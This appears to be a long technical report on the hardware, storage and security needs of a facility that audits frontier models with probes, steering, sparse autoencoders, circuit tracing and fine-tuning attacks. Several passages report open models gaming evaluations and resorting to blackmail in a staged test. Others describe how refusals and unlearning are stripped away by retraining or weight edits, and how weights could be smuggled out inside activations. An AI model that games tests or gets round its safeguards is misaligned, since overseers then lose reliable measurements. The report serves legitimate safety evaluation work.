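The institute's developers first timed vLLM-Lens on OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. They generated 1,000 answers on a single GPU and saved the activations of every token at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which saved no activations.

They then ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset, using nodes with four H100 GPUs each. The GPUs in a node split each layer between them, and when a model needed several nodes, each node ran one pipeline stage.

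| Model | Size | GPUs used | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion parameters | 16, on four nodes | 4 min 26 s |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 20, on five nodes | 5 min 43 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16, on four nodes | 3 min 22 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4, on one node | 1 min 56 s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2, on one node | 1 min 58 s |

The Kimi K2.5 test used 16 GPUs for 4 minutes and 26 seconds, or about 1.2 GPU-hours. The weights would need 2 TB at 16 bits each, but sixteen H100s with the standard 80 GB hold only 1.28 TB in total, so the weights must have been compressed. GLM-5 is smaller but took longer on more GPUs, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of running time.

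The developers measured these figures themselves, on the cluster where they had tuned the tool. They also compared vLLM-Lens with a version of nnsight, another research library, that runs on vLLM. vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times faster than the nnsight release available then. An nnsight version still in development was 1.9 times slower than vLLM-Lens on four GPUs but matched it on one, so the speed advantage may not last. At the time, nnsight's vLLM version lacked pipeline parallelism, and it ran out of memory when the developers tried it on several nodes.

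vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream. A researcher who wants to see which earlier tokens a layer attends to, or what a single expert computes, has to add hooks to the source code. vLLM is built to run models rather than train them, so the tool doesn't provide the gradients that helped auditors with models that misdescribed themselves.

### Three alternatives

nnsight is more flexible, and it separates the experiment from the machine that runs the model. A researcher writes code in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for AI research, on a computer that doesn't hold the weights. nnsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of the values to take from the model, the calculations to do with them, and the places to put the results back. It can send this graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded mainly by the US National Science Foundation that keeps large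 open-weight models loaded. NDIF runs the graph as part of the model's computation and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that sets three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a fixed value, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

An intervention graph can use the inputs, outputs and gradients of every part of the model, and can include a training loop. Many researchers can share one loaded model, because each graph changes only its own run. Anthropic's internal system Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each needs a separate copy of the model.

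This design would suit a secure facility in some ways. NDIF's server code is public, so a site could run it with no internet connection, and a guard could inspect a graph more easily than arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also think developers of proprietary models could adopt it. But NDIF's protections against misuse were designed for sharing open models. Users work with a copy of the parameters, so they can't alter the original, but apparently they could still save the parameter values. A facility would have to limit what a graph can return.

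*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's vLLM Hook, which is closer to vLLM-Lens. A configuration file specifies which parts of the model to save or change. Besides activations, vLLM Hook can save the values from which a model computes attention. One of its uses is to detect prompt injection, in which someone uses text from an outside source to try to take over the model. It also works with CUDA graphs, so it slows generation only a little. According to the repository page for an earlier version, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, saving data for only a prompt's last token takes the same time however long the prompt is. The configuration file in the paper is for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the paper is weaker evidence for use at frontier scale.

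Desai and colleagues built their system on DeepSpeed, a different inference engine, and tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on four 48 GB GPUs. The system can save every layer's activations in a single run and convert them into likely next words afterwards. An older tool ran the model again for each layer, and they report that avoiding these repeated runs makes their system up to 41 times faster. Some of their other results need checking. The caption of one speed table contains a reminder to replace dummy values, and another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

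| Tool | What it can reach | Largest model in the developers' published tests or pilots |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | 1 trillion parameters |
| nnsight with NDIF | Any part of the model, including gradients | 405 billion |
| vLLM Hook | Activations and attention | 8 billion in the printed example |
| System of Desai and colleagues | Attention, feed-forward and whole-layer outputs | 70 billion |

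### A behaviour found only in the largest models

Read and colleagues (2026), also at the UK AI Security Institute, provide the best argument for working at this scale. They looked for evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. They placed open-weight models in staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, including an Anthropic scenario where it has the chance to blackmail someone. They found signs of gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 showed evaluation awareness without clear gaming. It mentioned in about a quarter of runs that it might be in a test, but it resorted to blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. They didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models.

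A laboratory that could run only small models would have missed this. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also differ from the smaller models in their training. Small models also had little awareness to suppress in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, where the average scores of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were close to zero before any steering.

Later versions of both large models show evaluation awareness too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore evaluation lab, used a version of the Anthropic test and found awareness rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39% for GLM 5.1.

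The institute's team then steered GLM-5 to suppress its evaluation awareness, as Anthropic had done with Claude. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, irrelevant vectors changed the blackmail rate just as much. One came from a pair of sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. If the summary is accurate, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the vector suppressed evaluation awareness. Researchers would need to try many control vectors at each steering strength, which multiplies the number of runs.

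### GPUs, storage and software

Probing and steering need little more than the GPUs that run the model. The Kimi K2.5 test shows that sixteen H100s are enough for a trillion parameters in compressed form. Two nodes of eight H200s would hold such a model at 8 bits and leave enough memory for long conversations and several researchers working at once. An activation oracle can be a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights loaded onto the model that is already running, as in the documentation's example, so it doesn't require a second large model.

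The following estimates assume a model with 61 layers, each taking vectors of 7,168 16-bit numbers as input, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The running times are scaled from the Kimi K2.5 test and would increase with longer answers.

| Item | Storage or time |
|---|---|
| A trained probe or steering vector | 14 KB |
| Activations for 1 million tokens at one layer | 14 GB |
| Activations for one 1,500-token conversation at all layers | 1.3 GB |
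| Three probes on 371 samples | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Steering each layer in turn, at one strength, on 1,000 prompts | About 12 hours on 16 GPUs |

The activations need little storage because their size depends on the number and width of the model's layers, not on its total parameter count. Desai and colleagues calculate that a conversation of the same length with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take 1.97 GB, more than this much larger model needs. Main memory could fill up before the disks do, since vLLM-Lens holds activations in memory until it returns them. A hundred simultaneous conversations of this length with the larger model would take about 130 GB before compression. Only researchers who save activations in bulk, for example to train sparse autoencoders, need far more storage.

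The vLLM-Lens package is smaller than a megabyte and has a permissive licence. An isolated site also needs a matching version of vLLM, labelled texts for training probes, and usually another model to score thousands of steered answers. Installing nnsight as well would be sensible for experiments beyond the residual stream.

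## Decomposing activations into features: Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 and Google's Gemma Scope

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far more data to train than a probe because its task is more open-ended. A probe checks for one property that a researcher chose in advance, and a few thousand labelled texts are usually enough to train it. Researchers train an SAE without labels on billions of tokens, in the hope of getting an inventory of what the model represents, including things that nobody thought to look for.

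### What an SAE learns

A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning and may respond to several unrelated subjects. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. An SAE is meant to recover these directions, which are called features.

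Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE with two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector for one token. The encoder (the first equation) turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero. The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each nonzero entry is the strength of an active feature. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.

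Training adjusts the matrices W, the offsets b and the thresholds to minimise this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the SAE could rebuild the vector perfectly with thousands of active features, which wouldn't help explain it. If λ is too large, the SAE discards information that the model uses. Researchers don't know the best value beforehand, so they tend to train several SAEs with different values of λ on the same activations.

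The features come unlabeled, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and work out what they have in common. With tens of thousands of features, a project needs another language model to do this. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had a model write an explanation of each feature, then tested whether a model could use the explanation to pick out the texts that activate it. An isolated site would need to run such a model inside the facility.

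The SAE needs so many tokens partly because many features are rare. A feature that appears once in a million tokens turns up about 10 times in 10 million tokens and 3,000 times in 3 billion. The SAE also has far more parameters to train than a probe. For a model with activation vectors 7,168 numbers wide, an SAE with 131,072 features has about 1.9 billion parameters, while a probe has 7,169. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, tens of millions of tokens can be enough for smaller models, but a trillion-parameter model represents finer distinctions and needs billions. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million.

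### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

In February 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, described how it had collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. It ran 3 billion tokens through the model, about half the length of English Wikipedia, and saved the residual stream at one layer. The saved activations took up about 33 TB after compression.

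The storage follows from a short sum:

storage = tokens × vector width × bytes per number

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. At 2 bytes (16 bits) per number, one layer's activations take 14,336 bytes per token, or 43 TB for 3 billion tokens. If Goodfire saved the activations at that precision, compression reduced their size by about a quarter.

| Activations saved from 3 billion tokens | Uncompressed | With the same compression |
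|---|---|---|
| One layer of Kimi K2 | 43 TB | 33 TB |
| Four layers | 172 TB | 132 TB |
| All 61 layers | 2.6 PB | 2.0 PB |
| All 93 layers of Kimi K3, if its vectors are as wide as K2's | 4.0 PB | 3.1 PB |

(A petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB. The layer count for Kimi K3 comes from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*.)

Saving the activations took only about 480 GPU-hours, with ten nodes running for just under six hours. Moonshot stores the weights of K2's experts at 4 bits, which lets the model fit on one node of eight GPUs. Each node processed 14,000 tokens a second while saving activations, so a single node would have needed two and a half days. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive speed, the job would have taken almost a year.

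### Copying activations without stalling the model

To reach this speed, the company modified the inference server SGLang, which it judged would need fewer code changes than its competitor vLLM. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

Goodfire's engineers faced the same obstacles as the developers of vLLM-Lens, since SGLang also merges requests and splits the model across GPUs. They avoided some of these obstacles by running only prefill, the phase in which an inference server reads existing text and processes many tokens at once. Decode, the phase in which it writes new text one token at a time, is much slower. The engineers could skip decode during the collection run by preparing K2's answers beforehand and feeding them back as finished text. They could also ignore CUDA graphs, which mostly speed up decode. The six hours apparently don't include the time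 K2 took to write any such answers.

They also read the residual stream at the end of a layer, where every GPU already has the complete vector.

Getting the vectors to disk was harder. If the model had to wait for each one to travel from the GPU to main memory, it would spend much of its time idle. Goodfire's version of SGLang separates the work into four steps:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved part of its own memory and carries on with the model's computation. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU.
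2. The server puts a small record in a queue. The record contains the location of the copy, the text it came from and a signal that fires when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the ordinary processor waits for that signal and transfers the activations to pinned memory, a part of main memory that the operating system can't move, so the GPU can send data straight to it.
4. Another thread separates the merged batch into individual texts, labels every token with its source and position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

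The server cuts long documents into chunks and mixes them with other people's requests, so without the labels, a researcher could tell that a feature was active but not which words had activated it.

These buffers smooth out short delays, but if the disks are too slow on average, the buffers fill up and the model has to wait. Saving one layer of K2 at 14,000 tokens a second produces 0.2 GB a second per node, which ordinary solid-state drives can handle. Saving all 61 layers would produce 12 GB a second per node, or 122 GB a second across ten nodes. This requires no extra arithmetic, since the model computes every layer anyway, so nearly all the added work is in moving and storing the data.

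Goodfire trained an SAE on the saved activations and used its features to steer K2's reasoning as the model wrote it. In a live demonstration described by the podcast Latent Space, one feature was for Gen-Z slang. The company had already trained two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, according to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. So the method works at frontier scale, at least for one layer. But the account of the K2 run covers the engineering and doesn't give the SAE's size or a measure of how accurately it reconstructs K2's activations.

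### Reading the data back

Training the SAE probably took less computation than collecting its data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. For an SAE with 131,072 features and 3 billion tokens, this comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 19 hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed. Even with a million features, training would take only about 150 GPU-hours.

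Training requires fast disks, though. Eight H100s could train the smaller SAE in under two and a half hours, but only if they received the equivalent of 5 GB of uncompressed activations every second. The rate is so high because an SAE does little arithmetic on each vector, and a vector is thousands of times larger than the token it came from. Lieberum and colleagues had this problem with a model of only 9 billion parameters, where training a single SAE at full speed required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. They set up shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs.

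### Gemma Scope: SAEs for every layer

Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind built for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. They covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. In each layer, they trained SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward network's output, and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each sparsity setting counts separately.

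Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3's training is usually estimated at about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so 20% of it is at least 35,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed. Google also stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations, several hundred times as much as Goodfire did, although the largest Gemma 2 model is less than a thirtieth the size of Kimi K2.

As with the activations saved for probing, storage depends less on model size than on the numerical precision and the number of layers, places per layer and tokens saved. One vector from Gemma 2 9B at 32 bits per number takes about as much room as one from K2 at 16 bits, even though K2 has over a hundred times as many parameters. A collection for K2 that followed Gemma Scope's usual practice (three places per layer, 8 billion tokens, 32 bits) would need about 42 PB.

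Lieberum and colleagues stored activations instead of passing them directly from the model to the SAE, because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. They would prefer to pass activations directly where disk space is limited, where disks are slow, or where researchers already know which settings they want. An isolated site is more likely than Google to run short of disk space, because it can't rent extra disks for a month. It might store one layer's activations at a time and run the model again when it needs another layer's.

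The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 PB of stored data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and over a trillion trained parameters across all the tools. That is about as many parameters as Kimi K2 has. Multiplying out the settings listed by McDougall and colleagues gives more than 2,200 SAEs for the basic set alone, and the team also made a version of each for the chat models.

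Most research doesn't need the whole collection. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, for steering or finding features related to a behaviour. These SAEs cover four selected layers of each model. Four layers of K2 would take about 132 TB, which is a few racks of disks at most and probably much less.

### Tracing a computation through the layers

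An SAE shows which features are active at one point in the model but not how one feature leads to another, which circuit tracing tries to show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version developed at Anthropic, which uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, except that it learns to predict what a feed-forward network will output from what goes into it. In a CLT, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one:

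ŷ^ℓ = Σ (ℓ′ = 1 to ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′)

Here a^(ℓ′) is the list of features active at layer ℓ′, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward network at layer ℓ. The researchers replace the model's feed-forward networks with these predictions, add a correction for the remaining error on the prompt they are studying, and calculate how strongly each feature affects the others. They then remove the weakest connections to get a graph that a person can read.

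In one example, a model had to complete the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the prompt supplied the N. The graph showed features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature for writing "DAG". The team checks such graphs by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow, which they mostly do. But without the correction for errors, the largest CLT for an 18-layer test model matched the model's next token in only about half of cases, and the graphs don't show why the model attends to one word instead of another.

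The compute needed to train a CLT grows quickly with scale. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens, takes 210 H100-hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 H100-hours. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time, had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

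Their estimates can be extended to Kimi K2. A CLT has one set of encoder weights per feature and, on average, one set of decoder weights for about half the layers, so

parameters ≈ features × width × (1 + layers ÷ 2)

With six operations per parameter per token, this reproduces both of Anthropic's estimates to within about 3%. For K2, a CLT with 5 million features would have 1.1 trillion parameters, slightly more than K2 itself. Training it on 3 billion tokens would take about 11,000 H100-hours, or a month on two nodes of eight GPUs, if two nodes had enough memory for it, which they don't. It would also need the input and output of every layer, about 5 PB at 16 bits. (This assumes that the method transfers to mixture-of-experts layers without extra cost.)

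Specialised code that skips inactive features could greatly reduce the arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the number of parameters. McDougall and colleagues used such code and still trained full CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, they trained crosscoders, a related kind of network, on four layers. The public CLTs listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* are also for small models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

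Circuit tracing also needs gradients, because researchers calculate the connections by working backwards through the model. A facility that supported this work would need a second software setup alongside its inference server, and probably a higher-precision copy of the model.

| Project | Model | What the researchers trained | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | An SAE for one layer | 33 TB; about 480 GPU-hours to collect activations |
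| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion | Over 400 SAEs, or 2,000 with sparsity variants | About 22.5 PB; over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion | SAEs and transcoders for every layer; some multi-layer networks | About 110 PB; over 1 trillion trained parameters |
| Estimate by Ameisen and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9 billion | One CLT with 5 million features | 3,844 H100-hours |

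### Whether SAEs repay their cost

Some of the people who built Gemma Scope have since become less enthusiastic about SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Their main test used new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). They expected SAEs to have an advantage there, because a detector based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

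A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed.

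The probe also needed far less storage. Its training set had 4,046 prompts, and storing one vector per prompt from a model as wide as K2 would take 58 MB, compared with 33 TB for the SAE.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and their team made basic SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. They add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but that this accuracy may be a poor measure of their usefulness. Automated scores for how understandable the features are would be even less informative, if the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random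 Transformers* (2025) is right. Goodfire acknowledged in the Latent Space interview that, in practice, SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

If simple baselines do this well, elaborate interpretability tools in general, not just SAEs, may be worth the trouble on fewer tasks than people had hoped. Defenders of SAEs can answer that detecting known properties was never the best use of SAEs. A probe needs labelled examples, which nobody can provide for a problem they haven't thought of.

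The negative results give some support to this defence. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. They corrected the data before the main test, so the probe that outperformed the SAE benefited from this discovery. They suspect they could have found the problem by simpler means with more time, but they still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

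Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, which was much larger than the original. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less interested in new SAE designs and more interested in debugging strange behaviour and analysing circuits. Outside researchers still use the tools. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applied Gemma Scope 2 in May 2026.

For a secure facility, SAEs are hardest to justify when an evaluator has a specific question, because a probe will usually work better and require almost no compute. They are easier to justify for a long investigation of one model, where many researchers can use the same SAE. Even then, their mixed record in blind audits is a reason to start with one layer.

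### Cheaper ways to get features

For open-weight models, researchers can often download SAEs or transcoders that others have already trained. The Gemma graphs in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* use transcoders from Gemma Scope. For a closed model, none are available unless the developer provides them. A developer that has already trained SAEs for its own use could bring them into the facility with the model, which might save visitors more work than any extra hardware would. The visitors would then depend on the developer's choice of training data and layers, so they would want to check the SAEs against a sample of fresh activations.

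Starting from an existing SAE also reduces the work. Smith and colleagues found that training an old SAE further on chat data did about as well as training a new one. McDougall's team built its multi-layer networks from finished single-layer ones, also to save work. A facility might be able to update its SAEs this way when a developer brings a new version of a model, although a large change in the model could make the old features useless.

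*Group-SAE* (2024) trains one SAE for each group of layers instead of one for each layer. For circuit tracing, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a CLT training library designed for sites with few GPUs, according to Neuronpedia. Activation oracles are a possible replacement because they don't need a dictionary of features, and they beat SAEs on at least one model with a planted flaw. But each model needs its own trained oracle, and the oracle's descriptions can be wrong in ways that are hard to check.

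### Why the activations have to stay inside

Moving 33 TB would take about seven hours over a 10-gigabit connection, and the data fits on two large hard drives. Moving the activations from all 61 layers would take nearly three weeks over the same connection, so the machines that train SAEs should be on the same fast network as the machines that run the model.

Even one layer's activations pose a security problem. Nobody can inspect 33 TB of unlabelled numbers and confirm that they are harmless. Anyone trying to reconstruct parts of the model from its activations would have 3 billion examples. The model's weights take up just over half a terabyte at 4 bits, so someone could hide a complete copy among the activations and increase the total size by less than 2%.

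Researchers therefore have to do the whole analysis at the site, including training the SAE, labelling its features and testing them. The results they might ask to take away are much smaller. An SAE with 131,072 features for a model as wide as K2 is 3.8 GB at 16 bits, and a one-line description of every feature would fit in about 10 MB. A person could read a selection of the descriptions before releasing them, but the SAE is another file of numbers that no guard can interpret.

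## Fine-tuning attacks: OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Unlike probes, steering and SAEs, a fine-tuning attack changes a model's weights. This can take a hundred GPUs or more for a model that needs only sixteen to run.

Testers retrain models for two reasons. The first is to learn what a model could do if somebody removed its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the released version partly measures how well it refuses, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behaviour in public repositories, with tens of millions of downloads. The second reason is that a model may be performing below its ability in tests, as the sandbagging models did until their auditors fine-tuned them.

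### How OpenAI played the attacker

OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts.

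The test covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the team judged gpt-oss too far from the danger level for extra training to matter.

The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one round, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero while preserving its general abilities. The team also trained the model to be as capable as possible in each domain, giving it a web browser for biology and a terminal for hacking challenges.

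Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a GPU budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1 million pays for 256 GPUs for about 65 days. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount on the test.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

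| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below human experts |
| Written questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline but below o3; the released version refused and scored zero |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Below o3 but above the other open-weight models |
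| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before retraining, but within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

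gpt-oss improved much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and using a browser. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and rarely found anything useful online. Its hacking attempts usually failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

### How close this comes to the worst case

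A fine-tuning attack can set only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, because a stronger attack might reveal more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that more training on raw text might have added knowledge that RL couldn't. They also didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so their comparison overstates how far gpt-oss went beyond those models, which errs on the side of caution.

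If developers only compare each release with existing models, a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their result applies to a single model from 2025, and Kimi K3 has more than twenty times as many parameters as that model.

A simpler test only removes refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of medium-sized open models, examined "abliterated" versions of a model, whose weights had been edited to suppress refusal. These versions wrote realistic-looking recipes for indiscriminate weapons, but none of the recipes examined was sufficient to build one at home or went beyond what is on the web. This test requires far fewer resources than OpenAI's method, but it can't show what further training would add.

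METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI's test and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI initially gave the reviewers a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained version of another model, o4-mini. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations (METR's table adds up to eight). Among other changes, it replaced a version of the protocol test that overestimated performance and added training data closer to that test.

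This kind of review needs no hardware, and it seems to have made the attack stronger. But OpenAI limited the scope to changes it could make within 14 business days, and it didn't share its internal thresholds for "High" capability. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Reviewers who can retrain the model can run the attack themselves, so they don't have to rely on the developer to try hard enough.

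### How long safeguards last

Testing what a safeguard can withstand may take a few minutes of training or many hours, depending on the safeguard. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose a specific kind of knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge that could be misused from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations.

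The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. The best model from each unlearning method scored 24–32%. The strongest prompt attack on each raised the scores to only 27–39%, so an evaluator with black-box access might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack brought seven of the eight models back to 57–71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but its unlearning had left it barely able to write fluently. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights) could be enough to undo even the leading methods.

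Fine-tuning attacks also matter for models whose weights never become public, because they could give a cautious estimate of what users might one day extract with a prompt nobody has thought of yet. Across the models tested, the success of fine-tuning attacks was correlated with that of prompt attacks and usually exceeded it. Tampering with a model also took less computation than the leading automated prompt searches. So far, though, the evidence comes from small models and mostly from multiple-choice tests.

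In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make hazardous knowledge harder to recover by leaving it out of the training data. They filtered out text about biology that could be misused, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours.

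OpenAI saw less benefit from a milder form of filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. The two results are compatible, since a model can probably learn most of a subject from half the material. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. None of their defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included a relevant passage.

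A short attack can prove that a safeguard fails. To support a claim that a safeguard holds up, a facility needs to run long attacks of several types, which takes much more GPU time. *TamperBench* (2026) presents a common set of attacks, defences and measurements that testers could install. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release, and reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes an attacker could make.

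### How much memory training takes

Training every parameter with Adam, the usual optimiser (the method that turns gradients into updates), takes about 16 bytes per parameter, eight times as much as running the model at 16 bits:

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy of the weight) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16 bytes

The precise copy is needed because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam uses its two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, to calculate how far to move each weight.

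For a trillion parameters, this comes to 16 TB. Holding that takes 114 H200s with 141 GB each, or 15 nodes of eight, and activations need more memory on top.

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added ones need gradients and running averages. An adapter with 5 billion parameters, half a percent of a trillion-parameter model, takes 80 GB of memory to train, and the frozen weights take another 2 TB. Two nodes would hold both but leave less than 200 GB for activations, so three would be better.

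| Model | Parameters | Full training with Adam | LoRA, with frozen weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 0.12 trillion | 1.9 TB, 2 nodes | 0.24 TB, 1 node |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 trillion | 16 TB, 15 nodes | 2.0 TB, 2 nodes |
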